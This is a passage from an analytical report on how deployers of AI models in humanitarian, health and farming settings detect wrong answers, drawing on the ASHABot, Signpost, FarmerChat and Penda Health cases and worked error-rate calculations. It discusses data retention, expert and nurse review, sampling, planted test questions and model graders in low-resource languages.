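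Deleting conversations quickly limits what a thief can take, though by less than one might expect. Suppose that an assistant has 1,000 conversations a day and that hackers go unnoticed for 70 days, copying everything that they can see. They get the conversations already in storage when they arrive, plus all the new ones:

conversations exposed = 1,000 × (days kept + 70)

The hackers get 435,000 conversations if the deployer keeps them for a year, and 100,000 if it keeps them for 30 days. Cutting the storage period by 92% therefore reduces the number exposed by only 77%, and detecting intruders faster would also help. With the 30-day limit, the deployer can no longer investigate a complaint about a crop that failed after six weeks. Keeping a random 1% of conversations for longer would let reviewers study common errors, but the record behind any particular complaint would still be gone 99%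 of the time. Deletion also achieves little if the vendor or developer keeps its own copy.

Limiting access can exclude reviewers with useful knowledge. An agronomist can spot a wrong dose but may not speak Gikuyu, and a Gikuyu speaker from the same district may recognise the caller. Using reviewers from elsewhere protects the caller's privacy, but they may miss a local name for a crop. Access rules also need upkeep. In Yemen, WFP's 2025 audit found that the country office had not documented which staff could see or change which information in its database of aid recipients.

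A deployer can also have a language model read the conversations and give staff only summaries. These would show, for example, that many farmers in one district had asked about armyworm, or that users kept asking the assistant to repeat itself. But a summary such as "the assistant explained how to mix the pesticide" is the same whether the dose was 2 millilitres or 20. A model that saw only the English translation also could not detect that the farmer who asked about mosquitoes in fact grew mushrooms. Summaries are therefore better at showing what people ask about than whether the answers were right. Producing them also sends every conversation through one more system, which may belong to another company.

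### What the guidance asks for

The UN's principles for the ethical use of AI, adopted in 2022, call for privacy and human oversight, and require that any use of AI be necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The aid sector's common guidance on data responsibility, which UN agencies and major charities revised in 2023, recommends that organizations assess the risks before collecting data, and destroy the data once the purpose no longer requires it. Neither document specifies how many private conversations a deployer may keep to find a dangerous answer.

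A proper risk assessment is the natural place to decide that. UNHCR did not do a full assessment in Bangladesh. WFP did one in 2023 for the Houthi-controlled part of Yemen, but auditors found that it used 2018 data, set no clear timeline for reducing the risks and made nobody responsible for doing so.

For an assistant, the assessment should name the people who might want the conversations and estimate which errors reviewers would miss if the deployer deleted them. The answers will differ by subject. Few people would try hard to find out when a farmer plants beans, and a planting error may take a season to appear, so a deployer could reasonably keep those conversations, with names removed, for a year. The deployer of an assistant that advises refugees on asylum might delete conversations within days and look for errors mainly by testing the assistant with invented cases, accepting that this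 will miss some errors that only real use would reveal.

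## Can health workers and aid staff catch the errors?

If users rarely complain, a deployer can ask someone better placed to check for wrong answers. This could be a health worker who uses the assistant on patients' behalf, her supervisor, or aid staff who approve each answer before it goes out. The most detailed trial with health workers took place in 2024 in Salumbar district, Rajasthan. It tested ASHABot, the chatbot that identified a baby's "slow mother-in-law" as a mistake.

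Microsoft Research and the charity Khushi Baby built the assistant, which works on WhatsApp, for the government's village health workers. These workers start with three or four weeks of training, and each serves about 1,000 people. They usually take their questions to a nurse, who has 18 months of training and supervises workers in several villages. But they typically see her only once a week, and some have been scolded for not knowing basic facts.

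### 6,915 requests, 19 answers

ASHABot used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer questions based on government handbooks and guidelines. If it found no answer there, it replied "I don't know" and asked several nurses for help. Nurses can be wrong too, so the designers required three of them to agree before the assistant sent an answer to the user.

Twenty health workers and 15 nurses took part for 107 days.

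| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages from health workers | 1,761 |
| Clinical questions among them | 1,612 |
| Clinical questions ASHABot could not answer | 264 |
| Requests to nurses for help | 6,915 |
| Requests that nurses accepted | 1,491 |
| Questions on which enough nurses agreed | 19 |

The system sent the nurses about 364 requests for every agreed answer, and each nurse got more than four a day. An agreed answer took 59 hours on average, and by then the worker had usually found an answer elsewhere.

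The nurses had good reasons to ignore the requests. Nobody paid them for the extra work, and some thought the questions too basic for experienced health workers. Other questions were too vague to answer safely. One was about a dose but left out whether the patient was the mother or the newborn, and the nurse had no way to ask. When the software transcribed the BCG vaccine as "BCC", a nurse assumed it was a vaccine she had never heard of and skipped the question. She could have played the original recording, but nurses disliked doing that in public.

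Fear of blame also kept nurses quiet. One worried that everyone would find out she didn't know the answer to what might be a simple question. Most nurses ignored questions they couldn't answer instead of admitting they didn't know, so the deployer couldn't tell whether a nurse lacked the knowledge or the time. The researchers interviewed only nurses who had answered at least two questions, which left out some of those who could best explain why nurses don't answer.

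Requiring three nurses to agree protects against one nurse's mistake only if they answer independently. Two of the nurses were neighbours who discussed questions and typed answers on each other's phones. When one got a question about folic acid, they looked it up on Google together, so three matching replies were not necessarily three independent answers.

A more serious limitation is that the nurses never checked the answers ASHABot gave. Its designers adapted it from a system for cataract patients that sent every answer to an expert for verification. To spare the nurses work, the designers sent them only the questions ASHABot could not answer. ASHABot answered the other 1,348 clinical questions automatically, and a nurse would learn of a wrong dose in one of those answers only if a health worker brought it to her.

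### Would the workers have noticed?

After about a fifth of its answers, ASHABot asked health workers whether the answer was helpful, and 95.7% of the replies were "yes". But a worker can find a wrong answer helpful, since she often asks because she doesn't know the right one. Before the trial, two doctors graded the assistant's answers to test questions and gave average accuracy scores of 85% and 94%. Those scores seem to fit with the workers' replies, but the workers rated different answers, given to their own questions during the trial.

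If the answers in the trial were about as accurate as those the doctors graded, between 85 and 200 of the 1,348 contained an error. This estimate is rough because the doctors' scores are averages, which may not equal the share of fully correct answers, and because the questions were different. In the trial, 59% of the workers' messages were follow-up questions that ASHABot had suggested, which may have been easier for it to answer.

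Of the 18 health workers the researchers interviewed, only one recalled answers that conflicted with what she believed. She had sent 555 messages, far more than anyone else, and remembered two such answers. ASHABot had told her that people should take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, while she believed they should take them at night after food. It had also said her duties included helping victims of violence, but she thought they were limited to health. According to *ASHABot*, the assistant was right both times. She asked her nurse about the iron tablets, and the nurse agreed with her, so checking with a supervisor reinforced the mistake.

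Khushi Baby's field staff did find errors. Before the trial, they asked the assistant 374 questions and marked every answer. They judged nine inaccurate, and three of those came from discrepancies, such as conflicting doses, in government-approved documents. The team replaced them with answers that doctors had verified. Unlike the health workers, the field staff were looking for mistakes and had no patient waiting.

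### The swapped vaccines

One health worker told the interviewers that, at a crowded, chaotic vaccination session, she had swapped the vaccines meant for two babies, one aged two and a half months and the other three and a half months. She asked ASHABot what to do and was relieved when it replied that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She said she would otherwise have kept going back to the children's homes to check on them.

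She got help immediately and nobody scolded her. Whether the advice was right depends partly on which vaccines she had swapped, which the published account doesn't specify. If it was wrong, the children missed home visits that might have revealed a problem. Her supervisor also got no warning about crowded sessions, which could lead another worker to make the same mistake.

The assistant may not have caused that loss, though. The worker said there were questions she never asked nurses or doctors, so without the assistant she might have told nobody. The designers had promised not to show workers' conversations to their supervisors. If the designers had broken that promise to report the vaccine error, other workers would have had reason to stop asking the assistant about their own mistakes.

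Some health workers were already holding back questions. One avoided asking about domestic violence because she feared that a leak could expose her and harm the woman's family. Another typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to ASHABot was writing the replies. Several suspected that the charity, Khushi Baby, was monitoring them. Its staff and the researchers were reading the questions and answers throughout the trial, though not to assess the workers, but *ASHABot* treats the suspicion as a misunderstanding.

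A deployer could be more open and tell workers that a doctor outside their chain of command reads some conversations and may contact them if a patient is in danger. For the vaccine error, the doctor could advise on the two children and warn supervisors about crowded sessions without naming anyone. In a district with few nurses, supervisors might still guess which worker was involved.

### Checking every answer first

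The IRC took a more cautious approach with Signpost, its information service for displaced people. In the early pilots, the assistant drafted answers and human moderators checked them before they went to clients.

The software also had its own checks. Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes an imagined man in Baghdad who asks how to get a passport. The system searches almost 30,000 articles and sends the relevant passages to a language model with 166 rules, such as admitting when the articles contain no answer. A second program then checks the draft against 58 more rules and rewrites it if it breaks one. Some of these rules are very general. One forbids the assistant to act in a way that "might threaten humanity", which would not catch an outdated address for the passport office.

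Protection officers, the staff responsible for keeping aid recipients safe from harm and abuse, noticed that the chatbot was giving people orders in an authoritative tone, a problem the original quality standards did not cover. Signpost called such language "a big no-no" and added a standard that discourages it.

The tone matters because the user may depend on the organisation giving the order. Someone who receives legal help from the IRC might think she has to obey "report this to the police" to keep that help. A command also makes less allowance for what the assistant doesn't know, such as whether the user has papers or whether her husband is a policeman. People with experience of protecting refugees recognised the danger in these answers, which a fact-checker could easily have passed.

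Signpost's four standards require an answer to be sensitive to trauma, fit the client's needs, avoid harm and set realistic expectations. The team also considered other standards, including accuracy, but decided that the four already covered some of them. An answer could therefore be kind, clear and suitably modest but contain an old address for a clinic. If staff applied these standards in the pilots, the 77% of answers that passed their checks were not necessarily correct.

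The 70% gain in speed that staff reported is also hard to interpret. If a moderator used to spend ten minutes on each reply, a 70% gain would cut that to just under six. The gain is pure benefit if moderators saved those four minutes on typing. But if they also spent less time looking up addresses and opening hours, part of the gain came from weaker checking.

### From checking before to checking afterwards

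Checking everything takes a lot of staff time, and Signpost planned to do less checking in 2025. The team wanted an automatic evaluator that would cut the time people spent on evaluation by 80%. It also planned a test for deciding when the assistant could answer clients directly. These were targets, and the plan does not show whether the team met them.

By July 2026 the IRC was running a pilot in Mexico in which the assistant answered people directly. According to Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026), the assistant sorts incoming messages by topic and risk. It answers some by itself, answers others but flags them for staff to review later, and passes the most sensitive straight to a person. Before launch, the team ran simulations and tried to provoke bad answers. Specialists trained the assistant to recognise signs of distress.

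Answering all the messages used to take hours or sometimes days, but most people now get a first reply in under ten seconds. One family of three, newly arrived in Mexico City with nowhere to sleep, found a place in a large shelter the same day. A perfectly checked answer two days later would have been much worse for them.

However, a later review can't help someone who has already crossed the city to a closed shelter, unless staff can reach her quickly. And a harmless-looking question can get a harmful answer, so sorting messages by the sensitivity of the question protects a woman who mentions violence better than one who asks for the address of a food bank. Suppose 1,000 people write in, and the assistant correctly passes the 100 most sensitive messages to staff and answers the other 900 with an error rate of 5%. Clients would receive 45 wrong answers before staff saw any of them.

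Checking every answer would not catch all the errors either, especially as the assistant improves. If 23% of drafts fail, 1,000 drafts contain 230 failures, and if moderators miss a tenth of them, 23 reach clients. If the failure rate falls to 5%, there are only 50 failures, but moderators who rarely see a bad draft might miss half of them, and 25 would reach clients. These numbers are invented, but an IRC manager could measure the real ones by slipping a few known errors into the moderators' queue.

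### Reading every conversation in Lahore

Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, monitored their assistant much more closely. They built it to answer questions about menstruation, a subject that Pakistan's national curriculum omits and many families avoid. Thirteen women aged 18 to 22, all students at public women's colleges in Lahore, used it on WhatsApp for two weeks.

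The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on a Pakistani gynaecologist's responses to questions and myths that students had raised in workshops. Two of the researchers and a doctor monitored the conversations throughout. Across 403 messages, they saw no harmful or clinically inaccurate answers.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that such answers are extremely rare. When reviewers find no errors in a random sample of *n* answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. If the 403 messages include both sides of the conversation, there were about 200 answers, so the error rate could be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, an assistant giving 100,000 answers would give 1,500 bad ones.

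The researchers found a failure that an accuracy check would have missed. Many Pakistanis classify foods and medicines as "hot" or "cold" according to their supposed effect on the body. One woman asked whether her dental medicine was "warm" and had therefore increased her bleeding. The assistant took the word literally and repeated that drugs can have side effects. The answer was medically correct but didn't address her question. A doctor unfamiliar with the belief would probably have approved the answer.

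Every message could be read because the study was small, with the women and the assistant exchanging about 29 messages a day. At the same rate per woman, 10,000 users would produce about 22,000 messages a day, and reading each for one minute would take 46 people working eight-hour shifts. Real services can grow quickly. The International Rescue Committee's assistant for teachers in Nigeria went from about 400 users to 4,700, and the organization expected more than 22,000 by the end of 2026. Reading the same share of conversations would then take nearly five times as much reviewing time as with 4,700 users.

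Monitoring can also affect what people are willing to ask. When one of the women in Lahore asked who might read her conversations, the researchers reminded her that the consent form limited access to their team. She said she could ask her interviewer, a woman, anything, but would adjust her questions to the gender of any other readers. A service that hired men to read its logs could get fewer conversations about the most intimate problems, and might wrongly conclude that women had no such problems.

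### Why people stop checking

The health workers in Salumbar began by testing ASHABot with questions they could already answer. They also checked some of its other answers with nurses, doctors, handbooks or the internet. As these checks confirmed its answers, they checked less often, until some passed on its advice during home visits. One of the women in Lahore looked up a single answer on Google, found it matched, and decided the rest would be right too.

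A few tests like these reveal very little. If an assistant is wrong one time in ten, the chance that five answers chosen at random are all correct is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So even with an error rate most clinics would find unacceptable, more than half of the workers who checked five answers would find nothing wrong. The true proportion is probably higher, because a worker can test the assistant only on what she already knows, which tends to be the basic material that the handbooks cover best.

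ASHABot's messages mentioned its partnership with the state health ministry, and one worker said that whatever the government says is correct. When ASHABot and a nurse disagreed, workers were more inclined to believe ASHABot. One worker who was not satisfied with a doctor's advice used ASHABot to check it.

Some of this trust was reasonable. Workers had seen nurses make mistakes, and one had challenged a nurse who gave a woman a deworming drug in the third month of pregnancy instead of the usual sixth. The nurse said nothing would happen, so the worker reported her to a doctor at a monthly meeting. These workers can notice errors and report a superior, at least when they know the rule and have someone to tell. They had much less basis for doubting a detailed answer on an unfamiliar subject from a source that carried the ministry's name.

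Earlier studies summarised in *ASHABot* found that Indian health workers knew little about AI and tended to rely on it too heavily. The researchers expected the same, so in a training session of about 15 minutes they warned workers that answers might be inaccurate and advised them to consult a nurse when in doubt. Some workers still relied on the assistant without checking important information, and that advice would not help a worker who had no doubts about an answer.

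A more specific signal worked better. When ASHABot could not answer a voice message, it showed the worker its transcript of the message, and some workers saw that the transcript was wrong. After seeing these errors, a few stopped asking critical questions by voice. One chose to ask her nurse which vaccine to give, because she feared a misunderstanding could lead her to give the wrong one. Showing the transcript above every answer, including the confident ones, would give workers a chance to notice when the assistant had answered a different question.

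Workers trusted ASHABot more because it sometimes said "I don't know", and took this as a sign that its other answers were right. This trust could be misplaced, because the assistant couldn't always detect its own errors. If its search returned a passage about the wrong drug, it could give a wrong answer with full confidence.

The women in Lahore were more careful in some respects. One accepted the assistant's reassurance that she could take medicine for period pain, but chose a medicine she already knew. Others acted only when the advice matched what relatives or doctors had told them. These habits protect people against unfamiliar errors, but not against mistaken advice that their families also believe.

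### When someone else asks the question

Health workers outside the Salumbar trial had colleagues ask ASHABot questions for them. One worker asked how to protect newborns in a heatwave and played the spoken answer to a group of 16 or 17, but the system recorded only one user and one question. If each person in the group serves 1,000 people, that answer could affect the care of about 17,000.

A group can help, because one of the 17 might spot an error that the others missed. But the deployer would struggle to correct an error it found later. It could message the worker who asked the question, but would have to rely on her to remember who was listening and tell them all.

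The worker who asked about the heatwave also used ASHABot to help two women in her village who feared a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. She showed them its answer that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection did not cause infertility. Both came for the injection the next morning. The women had no chat history of their own to check, and if they later had a problem, they would most likely complain to her. She would then have to decide whether to pass on a complaint about advice she had given.

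The helper also decides what to tell the assistant. One of the women in Lahore asked on behalf of a friend with severe period pain, and the assistant recommended ibuprofen. She checked with her sister before passing this on, and the friend took it and felt better. Ibuprofen is a common treatment for such pain, but it can be dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer. The assistant could ask about ulcers, but the helper might not know whether the friend has one, and the friend might not want her to know.

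Sharing a phone creates similar difficulties. At least six of the 13 women in Lahore shared one with a mother or sister. One of them deleted the assistant's messages as soon as she read them, which protected her privacy but left her with nothing to show a doctor if the advice turned out to be wrong.

A deployer could reduce some of these risks by having the assistant ask whether a question is about the user or someone else before it gives medical advice. If it is about someone else, the assistant could give the user a short list of things to check with the patient and a phone number to pass on. Neither study tested this, and a health worker with ten homes to visit that day might skip the extra questions.

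### Who wants to find the errors?

People who check an assistant may have reasons to overlook its errors. India's government pays village health workers by the task. If arranging a contraceptive injection is one of those tasks, a worker gains from an answer that helps her persuade someone to have it. Nothing suggests that this motivated the worker in Salumbar, and the women's fear of infertility was a real obstacle to care they might have wanted. But *ASHABot* warns that official guidance may stress the benefits of contraceptives and play down their side effects. If an assistant answered from such guidance and a worker earned money by following it, they would be unlikely to correct each other.

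Deployers need to impress funders. *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (Beaty, 2024) reports that the International Rescue Committee (IRC) has looked to AI for efficiencies as the number of displaced people has grown. The IRC also has to raise the money to pay for the AI. It has urged technology companies to put AI to work for displaced people, and in the same appeal it presented Signpost's AI as "dramatically reducing response times".

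The fundraising page for the International Rescue Committee's *Signpost* says the assistant helps moderators respond instantly in more than 50 languages, including Pashto. Speed and the number of languages are easy to measure and appeal to donors. Checking whether the Pashto answers are right requires paying people who read Pashto, and their findings may make the service look worse. The page also says Signpost has 18 million "active users", but elsewhere the agency gives a similar number for everyone the service has reached since 2015.

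Funders may want good news too. Cisco's foundation has supported Signpost since 2015, and Cisco's account of the Mexican pilot includes reply times and the story of the grateful family, but no error rate. An employee who found that one answer in ten was wrong would bring bad news to both the IRC and the company that had just publicised the project.

Researchers have a similar problem when they help to build what they study. Four of *ASHABot*'s authors belonged to Khushi Baby, and a male field worker from the community attended the start of the interviews to put the women at ease. Khushi Baby also paid for participants' mobile data through another project and had given them their phones. The researchers acknowledge that response bias may have influenced the results. They clearly weren't hiding bad news, however, since they reported in detail that the nurses failed to reply.

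The IRC has also been candid. It disclosed that about a quarter of the early answers fell short, published its officers' complaint about the chatbot's bossy tone, and says that its current programmes are still unproven. Other deployers with the same problems may have published nothing. A funder comparing what each has disclosed could easily conclude that the IRC has the worse assistant, when it may just have had more people checking.

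## What can be found without waiting for complaints?

A deployer can look for wrong answers without waiting for users to complain. It can read stored conversations, phone its own assistant with questions it knows the answers to, and watch for users who repeat themselves or hang up. It can also call users back, run a controlled trial, or have a second model grade the answers. These methods catch different errors.

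### Four experts and 25,000 answers

Digital Green, the nonprofit behind FarmerChat, has published an unusually detailed account of how it reviews the assistant's answers. Its four reviewers, based mainly in Bihar, have worked for five to ten years as farm advisers, agronomists or trainers. They score each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance to the farmer's situation, mark what is wrong and write a better version. Singh and colleagues report that the reviews cover more than 25,000 answers. They built their tests from 11,966 of these, all about farming in Bihar.

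Because experts make mistakes too, two reviewers independently score 20% of the answers. If they differ by more than one point on any score, a senior agronomist decides. Another 10% of the queue is previously scored answers, which show whether the reviewers' standards are drifting. If the same answer gets 2 for safety in March and 4 in June, the reviewers may have become more lenient. Without these repeats, a manager could think the assistant had improved.

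Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time about quantities such as doses. They agreed less about choices such as organic or chemical pest control, where more than one answer can be right. Their agreement about doses is valuable because farmers can seldom spot a wrong dose, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In Rajasthan, for example, a health worker and her nurse shared the same mistaken belief about when to take iron tablets.

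### Half of the experts' facts were missing

An overall score for accuracy can hide a missing dose, so Digital Green breaks each expert answer into single facts. Suppose an expert recommends 120 kg of urea per hectare of rice, in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, on moist soil. That makes five facts: the total, the split, the two dates and the moist soil. A language model breaks up the assistant's answer in the same way and looks for matches. Two percentages summarise the result:

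recall = expert facts that appear in the assistant's answer ÷ all expert facts

precision = the assistant's facts that match an expert fact ÷ all the assistant's facts

OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini had a recall of 26.2%, meaning its answers included about a quarter of the experts' facts. Fine-tuning the model on those facts raised its recall to 50.3%. Expert answers contain about nine facts on average, so a typical answer went from including two or three of them to four or five.

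Half of the facts were still missing. Some of those may not matter much, and giving nine facts would make a phone call long. But recall doesn't show how important the missing facts are, because a missing safety warning lowers it as much as a missing tip.

Precision fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. A fact that is missing from the expert's answer lowers precision even if it is true, so the nearly half of the fine-tuned model's facts that didn't match were not necessarily false. To find false statements, Digital Green looks for direct contradictions, such as an insecticide dose of 5 millilitres per litre where the expert wrote 0.5. On 200 pesticide questions, the contradiction rate was 3.2% for the original models and 1.4% for the fine-tuned ones. The drop from about six contradictions to about three could easily be chance.

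Agronomists compared 308 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the fine-tuned model's 66% of the time. Yet the fine-tuned model scored lower on two widely used automatic measures, one that checks answers against Wikipedia and one that checks them against the retrieved documents. A deployer that relied on these measures might have rejected the better version.

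### Common questions first

Four people can read only a small fraction of the conversations. *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, an article from the think tank Center for Global Development written with Digital Green's chief executive, reports that FarmerChat has logged 16 million interactions with around 1.6 million farmers in six countries. The 25,000 reviewed answers would be about one in 640 of those interactions.

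Digital Green groups similar questions and gives priority to the common ones. About 20% of question types make up 70% of the volume, so correcting one answer about a common rice pest can help thousands of farmers. But the other 30% of the volume probably includes most questions about unusual crops and many from speakers of minority languages.

Suppose an assistant gets 100,000 questions and wrongly answers 2% of the 70,000 common ones and 10% of the 30,000 rare ones. That makes 1,400 wrong answers to common questions and 3,000 to rare ones. Reviewers who checked every common type of question but no rare ones would miss about two-thirds of the errors.

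Digital Green guards against this by also reviewing answers on unfamiliar topics, answers in which the model had low confidence, and answers that earlier reviewers had flagged, but gaps remain. On a combined measure of recall and precision, the fine-tuned model averaged 58.5% for maize and 47.1% for vegetables, and scored 22.7% for the timing of vegetable harvests. Singh and colleagues think the cause is a shortage of expert answers on those subjects. The reviewers are also bilingual in Hindi and English, so they could not check answers in Gikuyu.

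### How many answers are enough?

Reviewers who choose which answers to read can find many errors, but they can't tell how common errors are. For that they need a random sample. The 3/*n* rule applied to the Lahore conversations is a shortcut for the following calculation. If a proportion *p* of all answers is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

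(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Answers reviewed, none harmful | The true rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Suppose a deployer reviews 1,000 random answers, 20 of them in Gikuyu, and finds none harmful. It can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 300 of all its answers are harmful, but as many as one in seven of its Gikuyu answers could be.

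To check whether the error rate is below 1% in every language, the deployer needs to review about 300 answers in each. That number hardly depends on how much the language is used, so the deployer has to review a much larger share of Gikuyu conversations than of Hindi ones. When it calculates an overall error rate, it must weight each language by its share of all conversations.

Such samples are affordable. In the Rwandan study that found models outscoring clinicians, expert evaluators earned $9.17 per assessment. At that price, checking 300 answers would cost about $2,750, and checking 300 in each of eight languages would cost about $22,000. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* estimates that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, checking all the answers would cost more than $13 million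 a year, even at a tenth of the evaluators' price. The paper concludes that human review is unsustainable in real deployments, but its estimate assumes that every answer is checked.

A sample doesn't show which unread answers are wrong, though. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful answer they read. If they recognise only half, the true rate could be about 2% even if they find none in 300.

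### What reviewers of records cannot see

Reviewers can find harm that users have no way to report. In 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi, an assistant based on GPT-4o comments on clinicians' notes, and patients never see it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians read 1,469 records from 2024. The physicians judged that 99% of the advice fitted local guidelines, but they found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records, or 7.8%. Clinicians' final notes at least partly reflected 67 of those recommendations.

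The physicians also found invented or inaccurate content in 50 responses, and some of these errors were specific enough to fix. The model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. In 118 records, the model helped remove or reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes.

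But reviewers know only what someone wrote down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one health workers examined patients, wrote care plans and revised them after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patients, and later judged both versions of each plan without knowing which was which.

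Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The workers dropped laboratory tests for malaria that would have been negative, but added tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

If the health worker misses a symptom, it won't be in the notes, so neither the model nor a reader can take it into account. But missed symptoms explain only part of the result. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

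An agronomist reviewing a transcript of farm advice can check that the pesticide dose is right for armyworm, but can't tell whether the farmer's maize has a different insect. Reviewers also need to listen to the recording to catch mishearings, such as "mosquitoes" for "mushrooms".

### Asking questions with known answers

A tester can also pose as a user and ask the assistant questions whose answers the deployer already knows. This puts no real user's privacy at risk. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends a "golden dataset" of at least 30 to 50 typical exchanges with ideal answers.

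A test of 50 questions is enough to catch serious faults, but it can't establish that they are rare. Even if the questions were a random sample of what users ask, 50 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. If the deployer split the questions evenly across five languages, ten correct answers in one language would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26% in that language.

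Planted questions detect change better than the logs do. If the assistant gives the right pesticide dose every Monday for two months and then gets it wrong, someone may have edited a document, or the developer may have updated the model. The tester should ask the question more than once, since answers vary. Asking the same question in every language also compares languages more fairly than the logs do, since Hindi speakers and Gikuyu speakers may grow different crops and ask about different problems.

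Real users are a good source of test questions. For the Rwandan study, 101 community health workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses rejected those that were inaudible or lacked information a clinician would need, which left 5,609.

But those questions were clearer and more complete than most real calls. The workers had a day's training in how to describe a case, and instructions to find a quiet place and include details such as the patient's age. This is a fair test of medical knowledge, but it misses the errors a phone service makes when there is tractor noise or the caller leaves out details. To find those errors, a tester should call from a noisy field on a basic phone, speak the local dialect and sometimes leave out the name of the crop.

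Planted questions can't reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. The health worker who swapped two babies' vaccines asked a question that few test writers would have included.

### Repeated questions and dropped calls

Users often react to a bad answer even if they don't complain. A farmer who asks about mushrooms and hears about mosquitoes may repeat the question more slowly. A computer can check every conversation for repeated questions, calls that end in the middle of an answer, and people who never call back.

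Reviewers can find obvious errors faster by starting with conversations in which the user rephrased a question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are obviously wrong. Users rephrase their question after 60% of those answers, and also after 10% of the others, perhaps because they want more detail. That makes 30 conversations with a wrong answer and 95 without one. Obvious errors therefore appear in 24% of these 125 conversations, compared with 5% of all conversations, so reviewers would find them nearly five times as fast as by choosing conversations at random.

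But reviewers who look for repeated questions will find only the errors that users notice. A farmer who is told a wrong but believable dose has no reason to ask again.

Other signals are hard to interpret. FarmerChat users who looked at its visual stories had longer sessions, which the Center for Global Development notes could mean interest or confusion. When a phone company stopped charging for data used by FarmerChat, questions rose by 31%, but free data doesn't improve the answers. A caller who hangs up early may be angry, satisfied or out of credit.

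The person whose conversation is logged may not be the person who needed advice. *4 Lessons Learned From Global Digital Health AI Chatbot Failures* (Vota, 2025) describes a health pilot in Peru in which two participants needed caregivers to help them use the phone. If the caregiver could follow a long answer but the patient couldn't, the conversation would still look successful in the log.

### Can a model grade the answers?

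A language model can read and grade every conversation at night for a small fraction of what experts cost. But the model, like a safety filter, may be weakest in the same languages as the assistant.

Grading models do well on narrow questions with clear answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used a model to label whether assistants had refused a request, and native speakers of five Indian languages each checked 320 of the labels. They agreed with the model almost perfectly in four languages, but the Telugu reviewer rejected 68 labels, 46 of them on four requests. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to sort parts of clinical conversations into categories. The model's agreement with people was 0.85 in English, 0.81 in Hindi and 0.80 in Telugu, where 1 would be perfect.

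Judging whether advice is good is much harder. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models and three human reviewers scored answers about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two sets of scores, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What they judged | Two people | A model and a person | Two models |
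|---|---|---|---|
| Did the answer meet the task's checkable requirements? | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Was the language acceptable? | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Did it contain invented information? | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

On the last two questions, the models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the models agreed much less with people. A deployer that trusted the consensus of several model graders could be relying on a mistake they share. The human scores are an imperfect standard, because people did not agree closely with each other.

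The results were worst on answers to community health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, where the average correlation between the 14 models' scores and the human scores was only 0.09. These questions are the closest to what a village health worker might ask. Some of the models Mukherjee's team used, such as GPT-4 and Grok 4, are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better.

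Evidence on automated grading in African languages is mixed. *BabelJudge* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, which of two answers was better, then swapped their order. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 48% of the time. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the grader and a Swahili speaker agreed 95% of the time on whether English and Swahili answers meant the same thing. In one disagreement over tone, the grader treated a Swahili phrase about childishness as equivalent to "they're still learning", but the Swahili speaker found it harsher. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 generally gave language lessons lower scores than native speakers of ten African languages did, and the gaps were larger in languages such as Yoruba and Zulu.

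Spelling also matters, because most users in the Nepali health study typed in Latin letters. *Script Gap* (2025) tested whether a grader could judge if a medical model had understood messages written that way. The grader agreed with people on 19 of 20 messages in Hindi but only 15 of 20 in Nepali. With so few messages, the difference could be due to chance.

There is also evidence that a language's resources matter less to grading models than one might expect. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, the average score from three grading models matched the average from three people at least as closely in low-resource languages as in others. But Mukherjee and colleagues show that a model looks better when compared with the average of several people than with one person, because averaging removes some of the human disagreement. The result may also not hold for medical advice,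 which is a different task from grammar and translation.

The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that used a grading model without comparing its grades with people's. An unchecked grader could mislead a deployer who is comparing languages. Suppose it never flags a harmless answer but catches 90% of harmful ones in Hindi and 50% in Gikuyu. If 3% of Hindi answers and 5% of Gikuyu answers are harmful, it will flag 2.7% of answers in Hindi and 2.5% in Gikuyu, so the Gikuyu service will look slightly better even though it is worse. Correcting this requires native speakers who know the subject to grade a sample in each language, including answers that the model passed.

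### Calling people back

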